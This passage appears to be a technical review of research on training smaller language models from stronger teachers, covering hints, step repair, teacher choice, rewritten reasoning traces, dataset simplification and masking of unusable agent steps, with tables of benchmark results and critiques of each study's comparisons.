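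Overlap between training and test problems does not appear to explain the results. Mendes and colleagues found that 15 problems in IMO-AnswerBench seemed to share a source with their AIME training set, and excluding them made little difference.

### Hints during reinforcement learning

A milder use of a known answer is to turn it into a hint. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces NuRL, in which the model sees the question and the right answer, explains why the answer is correct, and condenses the explanation into a short hint. The hint names the knowledge the problem requires without giving steps or the result. Training begins with ordinary GRPO. Once that stops helping, any problem on which all eight attempts fail gets a second round of eight, and the model sees the hint in seven of them.

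Compared with GRPO alone, NuRL raised the average over six benchmarks from 35.9% to 37.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 79.3% to 80.1% for Qwen3-4B. Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of hint and found that the more a hint revealed, the worse the student did afterwards. When the hint was the answer itself, the student learned to output it without reasoning. STaR also gives the student the answer, which may be another reason it works poorly when the student cannot work out the argument itself.

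The small gains reported for NuRL do not contradict its poor results in Mendes and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues trained on problems of mixed difficulty, about two thirds of which Qwen3 could solve without hints. They found that hints are harmful when the student does not need them. With Llama, accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 58.0% when only failed problems received hints and 53.1% when all did. In the AIME set, the student initially fails nearly every problem, so nearly every problem receives hints, and Mendes and colleagues suspect that their student came to rely on them. They state that NuRL consistently did worse than GRPO, but this is true only with many attempts. At pass@1, NuRL was ahead on two of the three benchmarks.

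### Repairing the first wrong step: InT

DAIL starts from the expert's solution and moves it towards the student's style. Intervention training, introduced by Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, starts from the student's own failed attempt and changes as little of it as possible:

1. The student attempts a problem and gets it wrong.
2. The same model compares the attempt with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement, usually of fewer than 200 tokens. Replacements that contain the final answer drop out.
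3. The student continues from the replacement 32 times without seeing the solution. If no continuation is correct, the example drops out.
4. The student trains by SFT on the original attempt up to the error, followed by the replacement step.
5. GRPO then continues the training on the same problems.

Yang and colleagues tested the repairs on 334 olympiad problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times. Continuing from the original error gave a correct answer 0.07% of the time and solved 29 problems at least once. Continuing from the repaired step raised these figures to 1.56% and 80 problems. When the model wrote the repair without a reference solution, they were only 0.17% and 47. Simply starting again solved 40 of the problems. (The accuracy and coverage figures fit together only if each problem had about 128 continuations, not the stated 32.)

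The SFT step worked best when the training text ended at the repair. On a set of 235 problems, students trained this way solved 202 at least once, compared with 111 for students whose training text also included a correct continuation. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying a complete solution narrows what the student explores afterwards.

The main experiment compared several ways of preparing the student for GRPO. In the hint-guided version, the model sees the beginning of a reference solution. In the full-rewrite version, it rewrites its whole failed attempt with the solution in view. The middle column below shows the average score on the four test benchmarks, two of which use pass@8.

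| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Four test benchmarks | Training problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 25.1 | 5.5 |
| GRPO | 23.5 | 32.0 | 13.5 |
| Hint-guided GRPO | 16.9 | 29.9 | 23.1 |
| SFT on reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| SFT on full rewrites, then GRPO | 15.5 | 28.7 | 23.2 |
| InT, then GRPO | 25.6 | 34.9 | 28.8 |

Repairing one step beat rewriting the whole attempt by 6.2 points on the test benchmarks. Full rewrites raised accuracy on the training problems well above GRPO alone but lowered it on new ones, much as SFT did in Mendes and colleagues' experiments. SFT on the reference solutions did worst, and GRPO did not bring that student back to its starting level on the tests.

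In the average published by Yang and colleagues, InT is 5.5 points ahead of GRPO alone, but that average includes the training problems. On the four test benchmarks, the difference is 3.0 points. The IMO-AnswerBench score covers only 40 selected problems, and the other 360 were candidates for the training set.

GRPO did much better here than in the other two studies, perhaps because the training set contains only problems for which repairing one step led to at least one correct answer. The student was probably already close to solving these problems. Another possible reason is that most of the scores are for a single answer, a measure on which GRPO sometimes helped Mendes and colleagues' student too.

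It is less clear why the repairs work. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* found that a worked solution does not reliably help a model recognize errors, yet InT depends on the model finding the first error. The replacement step may succeed because it contains an idea from the reference solution, even when the model misjudges where the attempt went wrong. The filter in step 3 would accept such a repair because it checks only whether a correct answer follows.

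That filter also discards most of the hard problems, since only 1,076 of 4,048 produced a usable repair. Mendes and colleagues argue that when a student cannot write even a partly correct attempt, there is nothing to repair and the expert's solution has to be expanded first. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same student and problems. The roughly 3,000 problems that InT drops would be a good test of that argument.

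## Stronger models as teachers and rewriters

DAIL and InT take their targets from the student or a copy of it, so they fail when the student cannot use the expert's solution. A stronger model may succeed in those cases, but the developer must decide whether to use its reasoning as written or only its answers and ideas.

### Small students and strong teachers

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten students with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on solutions to MATH problems. They first compared QwQ-32B-Preview, a teacher that writes long traces with branching and backtracking, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a teacher of the same size that writes short ones. They then compared a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter one. Each comparison used only problems that both teachers had solved. The table gives average scores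 on five mathematics benchmarks for eight of the students.

| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
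| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and all five larger ones did better with long traces. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 52.3% on the MATH test set with short traces and 41.6% with long ones, a difference too large to be chance on a test of thousands of problems.

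The evidence against large teachers is much weaker. The smallest Qwen student scored 3.5 points lower with the 72-billion-parameter teacher, but 2.5 of those points came from five problems on AMC 2023. With teachers from the Gemma or Llama families, the same student scored only about 0.7 points lower with the larger teacher.

Size may partly be a proxy for knowledge, since a 1.5-billion-parameter student specialized in mathematics had a smaller gap than a general student of the same size. Long traces also seem to teach small students a style of reasoning they cannot use well. Training most strongly promoted stylistic tokens such as "wait" and "But". After training on long traces, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student wrote responses averaging 3,385 tokens, compared with 576 after short ones, and in one printed example it repeated itself without stopping. *Making Small Language Models Efficient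 Reasoners* (2025) reports that repetition caused over 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long DeepSeek traces.

Shorter reasoning is not always easier to learn, however. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two Qwen3-8B teachers with almost the same accuracy, one of which had learned to write more concisely. The student reached 58.96% with the ordinary teacher and 56.88% with the concise one. The concise teacher may have skipped steps the student needed, as terse expert solutions do.

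### The missing baseline

Li and colleagues compared the trained students only with each other. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase repeated the experiments with the same data and code and added the students' scores before training. In most cases, training made the student worse whichever teacher had written the solutions, so the original comparison mainly shows which teacher's solutions did less harm.

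The missing baseline also affected the remedy that Li and colleagues proposed, Mix Distillation, which combines one long trace with every four short ones (or one solution from a large teacher with four from a small one). It raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student to 45.9%, compared with 43.4% for short traces alone. But the mixed runs used batches ten times as large, so they made a tenth as many weight updates. When Kajitsuka and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student with the same batch size throughout, the large teacher's solutions alone worked as well as the mixture or better, so most of the apparent benefit of mixing seems to have come from making fewer updates.

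They then chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, where the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points. Training did help on most of them. The table shows accuracy averaged over four student sizes.

| Problems used for training | 14B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| All that the teacher solved | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| Only those that both teachers solved | 65.7 | 64.3 |

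Keeping only the problems that both teachers solved removed 12.7% of the larger teacher's examples and lowered its students' scores by 3.6 points. For the smaller teacher, it removed 4.8% of the examples and lowered scores by 1.8 points. The problems that only one teacher could solve were presumably harder than average, so this is some evidence against discarding hard problems. It is not conclusive, because Kajitsuka and colleagues did not test removing the same number of examples at random for comparison.

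The larger teacher's advantage came mostly from solving more problems. On a bracket-closing task, it solved 90 training problems and the smaller teacher solved 49. The two teachers' students differed by 18.5 points on average when each trained on all of its teacher's solutions, but by only 3.3 points when both trained on solutions to the problems that both teachers had solved. Most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task.

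### Which teacher suits which student

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 teachers with five students on the same 5,000 mathematics problems. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Thinking was a better teacher than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 for four of the five students. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved 88.3% of the test problems itself but was the second-worst teacher for every student. One student, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 15.2% after training on GPT-OSS-120B's traces and 28.1% after training on DeepSeek-R1's.

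Choosing the most probable traces, as GRAPE does, would not have found the best teacher. For Qwen2.5-7B, traces from Magistral-Small had an average loss of 0.55 per token and led to a score of 47.6%. Traces from Qwen3-8B had a higher loss, 0.65, and led to 52.0%. Those from GPT-OSS-20B, at 1.36, led to 42.7%. Yang and colleagues argue that a good trace is unfamiliar enough to teach something but still within the student's repertoire. They measure this with the rank-surprisal ratio:

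RSR = Σₜ rank(yₜ) / Σₜ [−log p(yₜ)]

Tokens at each position are ranked from most to least probable, starting at 1. A target token with probability 0.05 has a surprisal of 3.0, so its ratio is 2/3.0 = 0.67 if it is the student's second choice and 12/3.0 = 4.0 if it is the twelfth. A lower ratio is better. Across the teachers, the ratio predicted a student's final score with an average rank correlation of 0.86.

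Some of the tokens that Diao and colleagues want to suppress score well on the ratio. In a confident conflict, the student gives the target token a low probability but may still rank it second, which earns it a good score. The two recommendations may be compatible, since Diao and colleagues were trying to prevent forgetting and Yang and colleagues measured only mathematics. The traces that most improve a student's mathematics could also do the most harm to its performance on other tasks.

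A developer can also train the teacher to write reasoning suited to the student's capacity. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) reports that this works better than discarding examples or using a weaker teacher as an intermediate step.

### TraceForge: a strong model's answers with familiar reasoning

Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, keeps a strong teacher's answers and replaces the reasoning with traces in the style of the student's own model family. The motive is partly practical, since some companies show users only a summary of their models' reasoning. The procedure has four steps:

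1. A generator from the Qwen family trains on 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max. It learns to write the reasoning trace when given everything else, including the answer.
2. A second model, the critic, learns to tell real Qwen traces from generated ones.
3. The two train against each other for five rounds. Traces that fool the critic become training data for the critic, and the others become preference pairs for the generator.
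4. The generator writes several traces for each of the teacher's answers, and the critic selects the most convincing.

GPT-6.1-Sol, used as an independent judge, gave generated traces an average probability of 0.68 of being genuine, compared with 0.66 for real traces. The average was 0.82 when the critic chose the best of four candidates. Because this is well above the score for real traces, it suggests that the critic favors traces that look typical. Neither the judge nor the critic checked whether the reasoning was correct.

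Wang built five training sets from the same 5,000 prompts, taken from coding sessions with Anthropic's Fable 5, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on each. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test how well models write short Python programs.

| Source of reasoning | Source of answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.63 | 52.38 |
| TraceForge | Fable 5 | 68.29 | 59.52 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 46.95 | 24.60 |
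| Trace Inversion | GPT-6.1-Sol | 3.66 | 6.61 |
| TraceForge | GPT-6.1-Sol | 59.15 | 60.05 |

With Fable 5's answers held fixed, the generated traces scored higher than Fable 5's own traces by 3.7 points on HumanEval+ and 7.1 points on MBPP+. The scores are consistent with test sets of 164 and 378 problems, so the differences would be 6 and 27 problems.

Each result comes from one training run, and scores varied widely within runs. The student trained on Fable 5's reasoning fell from 61.6% to 33.5% on HumanEval+ between steps 900 and 1,200, then recovered to 64.6% by the end. Wang repeated the evaluation at step 1,200 and got the same result. Comparing each student's best checkpoint on each test shrinks TraceForge's lead to 1.8 and 2.1 points. TraceForge was still ahead on MBPP+ at all five checkpoints and on HumanEval+ at four, so some advantage is likely.

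Wang suspects that the student learns more easily from a familiar style, but acknowledges that the experiment does not separate style from the other differences between the pipelines. The traces may also differ in completeness. Wang writes that no provider releases its real reasoning traces, yet describes the Fable 5 reasoning in the dataset as real. If that reasoning consists of summaries, the generated traces may have helped by supplying missing steps.

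The Qwen3.8-Max result also counts against a simple explanation based on style. Its traces are real examples of the style the generator imitates, yet they produced a much weaker student. Its answers also differed, so the comparison isn't conclusive. In another variant, Qwen3.8-Max wrote the final answers after reading TraceForge's traces, and Wang reports (without scores) that the student did about as well as with Fable 5's answers. That would suggest the traces already contained what the student needed from Fable 5.

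Wang gives no score for the student before fine-tuning, so the results can be used to rank the five training sets but, as in Li and colleagues' study, not to tell which of them improved the student.

### Scores near zero

The largest contrast in the table is between the two training sets that share GPT-6.1-Sol's answers. The student scored 59.15% and 60.05% when trained with TraceForge's reasoning, but only 3.66% and 6.61% with reasoning from Trace Inversion, another method for reconstructing hidden traces. Scores this low usually mean that a model's output is unusable, not that it can no longer program.

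Several of Wang's results support that reading:

- The Trace Inversion student did as well as the others on three multiple-choice tests, which it answered without writing out its reasoning.
- It solved 42.6% of MBPP+ at step 900, before falling to 6.6%.
- Its responses increasingly fell into loops, in which it repeated sentences with small changes or derived the same result again and again.
- The TraceForge student trained on the same answers also began near zero, solving one HumanEval+ problem out of 164 at step 300. It is unlikely to have learned to program from the rest of 5,000 examples, and more likely to have learned to finish its responses in a form that the test accepts.

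Wang does not report how many responses ended properly or contained a runnable program. Without those figures, the gaps of 55 and 53 points can't be read as differences in reasoning quality. Comparing the best checkpoints instead reduces the gaps to 37 and 17 points.

The collapse may also be specific to this experiment, because *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), which introduced Trace Inversion, reports that the method improved student models in mathematics, science and coding. Wang notes that the paper also found weaker results on some coding tests, which it linked to mismatches in style and format.

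Rewriting a teacher's traces can make a student model much less accurate. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes doing this deliberately to make the traces poor training data. Llama-3.2-3B scored 57.7% on GSM8K after training on the original traces and 8.6% after training on the rewritten ones.

### Letting the student veto improbable tokens

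Instead of rewriting a strong model's traces afterwards, a developer can involve the student while the teacher is writing. Kim, Seo and Lee (2025), in *In Their Own Words*, call their version reverse speculative decoding. At each position:

1. The teacher samples a token.
2. The student computes its own probability for that token.
3. If the probability is at least 1%, the token stays. Otherwise the student samples a replacement from its own distribution.

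Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, while the student gives them 0.005 and 0.6. The student rejects the first token whenever the teacher proposes it, so the second appears with a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 and the first almost never appears. In DAIL's mixed decoding, the student instead proposes tokens and a better-informed copy decides whether to accept them. In Kim and colleagues' method, neither model sees a solution, and the known answer is used only to filter finished traces.

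The student was Qwen3-0.6B, and the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The experiment used s1K, a set of 1,000 difficult problems, with 16 attempts at each. "Improbable tokens" are those to which the student assigns a probability below 1%. The score is an average over three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond.

| Training traces | Problems solved | Improbable tokens | Average score |
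|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 25.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | 6.70% | 20.64 |
| 7B teacher | 234 | 2.98% | 20.34 |
| Student alone | 122 | 0.00% | 25.80 |
| Student proposes, teacher vetoes | 184 | 0.72% | 20.88 |
| Teacher proposes, student vetoes | 180 | 0.09% | 27.21 |

The student rejected only 0.64% of the teacher's tokens, yet the resulting traces were the only kind that improved the student. Its own traces did not help, even when Kim and colleagues allowed 203 attempts per problem to match the amount of computation. The 1.3-point gain therefore seems to depend on something from the teacher. The gain is small, though, and Kim and colleagues chose the 1% threshold from four candidates using the same benchmarks. Thresholds of 3% and 10% gave gains of less than half a point, and 0.3% made the student worse.

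The other traces again did harm partly because the student left responses unfinished. Guessing on GPQA-Diamond should score 25%, but the student scored 12.9% after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 4.2% after training on those with a teacher's veto. Kim and colleagues found that in the second case the student often ran out of tokens before answering. On the three mathematics benchmarks alone, the student averaged 26.4 before training, 23.2 with DeepSeek-R1's traces, 26.5 with the teacher's veto and 27.4 with the student's veto.

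The amount of training text differs too. The student's veto produced complete traces for only 180 problems, and for the others, the student trained on the first 128 tokens of a failed trace. The student that learned from DeepSeek-R1 trained on 1,000 complete traces. Kajitsuka and colleagues' results suggest that more training can itself cause more damage.

The veto appears to change the wording more than the argument. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of traces for the same problem and found the reasoning about equally complex. The improbable tokens were often connecting words that mark a change of direction, much like the stylistic tokens that Li and colleagues identified.

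Traces made for one student model rarely suited another. The table compares traces made with Qwen3-0.6B to traces made with the student itself, for each student on which Kim and colleagues tested both.

| Student | Before training | DeepSeek-R1's traces | Made with Qwen3-0.6B | Made with this student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.29 | 34.67 | 34.84 | 41.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.11 | 44.95 | 42.02 | |
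| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.50 | 5.02 | 7.71 | 8.59 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.46 | 3.93 | 5.21 | |
| Phi-4-Mini | 18.66 | 19.25 | 21.48 | |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | 40.95 | 37.23 | 33.39 | |

Only Phi-4-Mini benefited from another student's traces. Even within the Qwen3 family, these traces lowered the scores of both larger models, and Qwen3-4B did better with DeepSeek-R1's unaltered traces. A shared family style, which TraceForge relies on, may therefore not be enough to make a trace suitable.

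The method also has practical limits. The two models need compatible vocabularies, because the student has to score each of the teacher's tokens. Repeating the procedure in three shorter rounds left Qwen3-0.6B at 23.7%, below its starting level. The teacher solved only 234 of the 1,000 problems, so the hardest ones contributed little more than the opening of a failed attempt.

### Simplifying the problem: Middo

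A stronger model can also make a demonstration easier by changing the question. In *Middo*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025) do this as one part of a system that revises a dataset between rounds of SFT. They fine-tune the student for one pass and call a demonstration hard if its loss, both before and after, is above the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. GPT-4o-mini then writes a simpler version, which permanently replaces the original. Two other components improve examples that the student rates as poor and add new ones in thinly covered areas.

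Tang and colleagues tested the simplification step by removing it and keeping the other two components. The scores are averages over four benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca.

| Round | Hard examples simplified | Full system | Without simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,180 | 38.25 | 37.79 |
| 2 | 299 | 38.97 | 38.27 |
| 3 | 242 | 39.01 | 36.87 |

Simplification helped in every round, by less than a point in the first two and by 2.1 points in the third. Nearly half of the third-round difference came from HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, on which scores moved by several points between rounds. The difference on MATH was 0.5 points. Without repeated runs, it is hard to say how much of the improvement is noise.

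The comparison by Tang and colleagues also leaves out dropping the hard examples, the alternative that matters most here. When they removed the simplification step, they kept those examples in the dataset unchanged, so the experiment does not show whether dropping the few hard examples would have worked as well as simplifying them.

Much of Middo's gain probably comes from GPT-4o-mini's better writing. Over three rounds, the full system raised the student's average on eight benchmarks from 32.5% to 39.6%. Replacing all of Alpaca's responses with GPT-4o-mini's gave 40.8%, and applying Middo to that dataset raised the score to 43.0%. Training only on the roughly 8,800 examples that Middo produced from the original Alpaca gave 42.6%, more than training on those examples together with the untouched ones.

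The paper's own example of simplification shows what can go wrong. The original prompt asks for the mode of 23, 16, 22, 19, 24 and 21. GPT-4o-mini changed this to ask for the number that appears most often in 3, 7, 2, 3, 5 and 7. The new version drops the word "mode", so the student doesn't learn the term. The original list also has no repeated number, and a good response would have explained that it has no mode. In the new list, 3 and 7 each appear twice, so the question has no single answer.

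The instructions to GPT-4o-mini allow this kind of change because they permit new scenarios and settings and do not require the answer or the concept to stay the same. When only the target is rewritten, the student still practises answering the original question, but when the question is simplified, a lower loss may mean only that the student is learning something else. Testing the student on the original hard prompts after training would show whether it had learned to answer them.

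## Agent trajectories: masking or rewriting the unusable steps

An agent works through a task in turns. In each turn, it writes reasoning and an action, such as a command or tool call, and the environment returns a result that becomes part of the prompt for the next turn. A trajectory is the record of the whole attempt. SFT trains the student on every response in it, so one demonstration may contain dozens of training targets. Most may be worth imitating, while a few contain mistakes or rely on information the student won't have.

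Discarding whole demonstrations therefore wastes more good material with agents than with mathematics problems. If each step has a 5% chance of being unusable, only 21% of 30-step trajectories contain no such step. A developer can keep the rest by giving each turn k a weight wₖ in the loss:

L = −Σₖ wₖ Σₜ log p(yₖ,ₜ | cₖ, yₖ,₁ … yₖ,ₜ₋₁)

Here cₖ is the prompt at turn k, including the earlier turns, and yₖ,ₜ is token t of the response. Setting wₖ to 0 masks turn k, so the student doesn't learn to write it but still sees it in the prompts for later turns. Training pipelines already leave tool results out of the loss this way.

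Rewriting is harder with agents, because the results recorded after an action depend on that action. A rewriter can change the reasoning around an action and leave the rest of the record valid, but to change the action itself, the developer has to run the environment again. One baseline in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) does this for whole trajectories. The teacher sees its own successful run and solves the question again in fewer steps, with new searches.

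### A robot planner whose teacher had a memory

*AgenticRoboRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared masking and rewriting on a language model that plans for a simulated robot. The planner calls skills, and a separate model with frozen weights turns each call into movements. The teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, could consult a memory of general rules and of action sequences that had worked on each task. It succeeded in 74.0% of test attempts with the memory and 57.9% without it.

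The student, Qwen3.5-9B, had to work without the memory. Before training, giving the student the memory raised its success rate only from 18.1% to 18.9%, so a copy of the student with the memory in its prompt would have been a poor teacher.

Many of the teacher's responses referred to the memory. The rewriting procedure has four steps:

1. A script removes the memory lookups and their results from each recorded attempt, which leaves the prompt the student would have seen at each turn.
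2. It flags a response that contains keywords referring to the memory, repeats eight consecutive words from it, or includes a number found only in a removed result.
3. A model rewrites the reasoning and other text that refer to the memory. The arguments of tool calls stay the same.
4. A judge checks each rewrite, and only those it labels "OK" become targets.

Suppose the memory records that the gripper should descend 0.12 metres before closing on a certain bowl. The teacher writes, "The task memory gives 0.12, so I will lower the gripper by that amount," and calls the tool with 0.12. A rewrite might replace that sentence with "The gripper has to reach the rim of the bowl before it closes" and keep the same call. This removes the reference to the memory, but nothing in the student's prompt explains the number, so the student can only memorize it. Memorizing can work on this test, which uses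 the training tasks with different starting positions, but it would be less useful on a new task.

The alternative was to leave the flagged responses out of the loss. The table gives success rates over 800 attempts on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that swaps the positions of objects or changes which object the instruction names.

| Flagged responses | Target turns | Updates | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
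| No training | | | 18.1% |
| Masked | 27,110 | 424 | 55.2% |
| Rewritten | 40,047 | 438 | 60.2% |
| Rewritten | 40,047 | 626 | 64.6% |

After one pass through its data, the student trained on rewrites was 9.4 points ahead, but it had received 48% more updates. At a similar number of updates, its lead was 5.0 points, or 40 attempts. That lead is about twice the standard error if the attempts are independent. Each result comes from a single training run.

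The comparison at similar update counts may even favour masking, because scores often improve as the learning rate falls. In the main training run, the rate follows a cosine curve down to 10% of its peak. If both runs followed such a curve over their full length, the masked run's rate had reached that minimum by step 424, while the rewriting run's rate was still at about 29% of its peak at step 438.

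Comparing the runs at the same number of updates does not remove the difference in coverage. By step 438, the rewriting run had used about 28,000 targets, close to the masked run's total. If the 12,937 additional targets are the accepted rewrites and training shuffled the data, about 9,000 of those 28,000 were rewrites. Regardless of their wording, these rewrites may have helped the student by teaching it what to do in situations that masking left out. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two datasets differ in both content and coverage and so do not isolate the effect of rewriting.

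A clean test would need a third student trained on the flagged responses in their original wording, because masking removes targets and so can't match rewriting's coverage. Comparing the third student with the rewriting student would isolate the effect of the new text, and comparing it with the masked student would isolate the effect of coverage. All three would need the same trajectories, number of updates and learning-rate schedule, with several training runs each. Unequal numbers of updates weakened Wang and colleagues' comparison between keeping and dropping failed rewrites.

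A fourth student could be trained with only the sentences that mention the memory masked. *AgenticRoboRL* masks the whole response, including the tool call, so the student loses the teacher's action along with the unusable explanation.

### The same sentences, masked or rewritten

Liu, He and colleagues (2026) ran most of this cleaner test in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*. Their agents, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, generated trajectories with a prompt that included a "skill", a set of written instructions for a type of task. Each model then trained on its own successful trajectories with the skill removed from the prompt. Between 18% and 75% of these trajectories contained a reference to the missing instructions.

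To find the references, a small classifier examines each sentence. It uses the student's internal representation of the sentence and a measure of how much the skill raises each token's probability:

Δ = log p(token | prompt with skill) − log p(token | prompt without skill)

The measure alone is not enough, since a skill also makes sensible plans more likely. "I should open the container" may have a positive Δ even though it cites nothing. The internal representation helps separate such plans from sentences that begin "According to the provided guide".

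The selected sentences are then either masked or rewritten. Another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, does the rewriting and checks each rewrite for coherence and leftover references. Actions stay in the loss in both cases, and all students train on the same trajectories for three passes. The table gives the success rate, then the share of test attempts that refer to absent guidance. ALFWorld has text-based household tasks, WebShop has online shopping tasks, and ARC-AGI-1 has visual puzzles.

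| Student and task | Original text | Masked | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ALFWorld | 83.9 / 16.1 | 85.0 / 4.4 | 85.4 / 1.8 |
| 4B, WebShop | 39.2 / 46.0 | 41.6 / 3.4 | 37.4 / 13.2 |
| 4B, ARC-AGI-1 | 13.3 / 15.8 | 16.8 / 1.3 | 9.8 / 1.3 |
| 9B, ALFWorld | 82.8 / 33.9 | 85.8 / 1.8 | 83.6 / 2.6 |
| 9B, WebShop | 46.8 / 12.2 | 47.0 / 1.0 | 49.2 / 0.8 |
| 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 27.5 / 37.3 | 29.5 / 10.3 | 29.5 / 6.0 |

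Masking and rewriting both removed most of the references, but neither reliably changed the agent's success rate. The largest difference, 7 points in favour of masking on ARC-AGI-1 with the smaller student, is probably due to chance. When Liu, He and colleagues masked sentences chosen by two other methods, the same student scored 11.5% and 10.0%, about the same as with rewriting. With LoRA instead of full training, rewriting had the higher success rate in four of six comparisons.

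Masking probably did no harm here because it removed only 0.08% to 1.21% of the 4B student's target tokens, whereas in *AgenticRoboRL* it removed about a third of the target turns, including the actions. The two studies also test different things, because a model that wrote its own demonstrations has little to learn from new wording, while the robot student was imitating a larger model that had knowledge it lacked.

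Choosing the right sentences to mask mattered more than how much text was masked. On WebShop, masking the same number of random sentences left references in 49.4% of the smaller student's attempts, compared with 3.4% when the selected sentences were fully masked. Reducing the loss on the selected sentences without removing it left references in 28.4%.

Simpler remedies failed. When the teacher was instructed to follow the skill without mentioning it, the share of ALFWorld trajectories that mentioned the skill rose from 38.9% to 51.9%, and some referred to the instruction itself. Peng and colleagues got a similar result when they told a model to hide the answer. Reinforcement learning after SFT on the original text left the rate of mentions at 69–86% of its earlier level, because the reward depended only on success.

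Masking is also cheaper. For 2,281 ARC-AGI-1 trajectories, rewriting the selected sentences cost $165 in calls to the other model, and masking cost nothing. Both methods first required about $464 of labelling to train the classifier.

### Masking the mistakes in failed runs

In both of those studies, the text was unusable because of what the student couldn't see. A step can also be unusable because it is wrong. Developers usually respond by discarding every failed trajectory, which would remove 61% of the data in one set of about 25,000 attempts to fix software bugs. But Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) examined 20 of the failures by hand in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* and classified at most 24% of the steps as mistakes.

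Their method keeps the failed trajectories and masks the harmful steps. A critic, Claude 4 Sonnet, reads each trajectory without being told whether it succeeded and labels every step good, unnecessary or harmful. Harmful steps in failed trajectories get a weight of 0, and all other steps get a weight of 1. Labelling 5,000 failed trajectories cost $660.

In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a blog post about the work, the JetBrains Research team gives two reasons for masking mistakes instead of deleting or rewriting them. Masking avoids inventing situations that never occurred, and it keeps the mistake in the prompt so the student can learn how to recover from it. In the post's example, the agent starts editing code at step 4 before reproducing the bug, contrary to its instructions. The student would not train on step 4 but would see it while learning the later steps.

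The student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and the test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Each score is an average over seven evaluations.

| Training trajectories | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, unmasked | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, failures masked | 32.2% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, both masked | 29.4% |

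Masking the failures beat discarding them by 1.3 points, or between six and seven issues (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3 points). The masked set is also twice as large as the one without failures. Slinko and colleagues did not test adding more successes instead, although the full dataset contains about 9,750 successful trajectories, enough to add nearly 5,000.

On 444 human-labelled steps, the critic found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not harmful. It flagged only 7.1% of the steps in failed trajectories. Better labels could therefore increase the benefit, but they could be expensive.

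The last row of the table is harder to explain. Masking the 4.1% of steps that the critic flagged in successful trajectories lowered the score by 2.8 points. The critic may have flagged useful steps, or scores may vary more between training runs than the confidence interval suggests. Slinko and colleagues repeated the training only for sets of failed trajectories, where three unmasked runs averaged 28.5% and two masked runs averaged 29.7%. The blog post gives the unmasked score as 27.7%, the lowest of the three, so it overstates the effect of masking.

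With a more reliable signal, masking also works in successful trajectories. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used text patterns to find error messages from tools, such as the one returned when an agent requests lines beyond the end of a file, and masked the steps that caused them. It left steps unmasked if the errors came from reproducing a bug or running tests, because such errors are a normal part of the work. Removing the masking lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified from 42.2% to 40.2% for an 8-billion-parameter student and from 52.6% to 50.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The losses were slightly larger, at 2.4 and 3.0 points, when the students did not train on tasks in order of difficulty.

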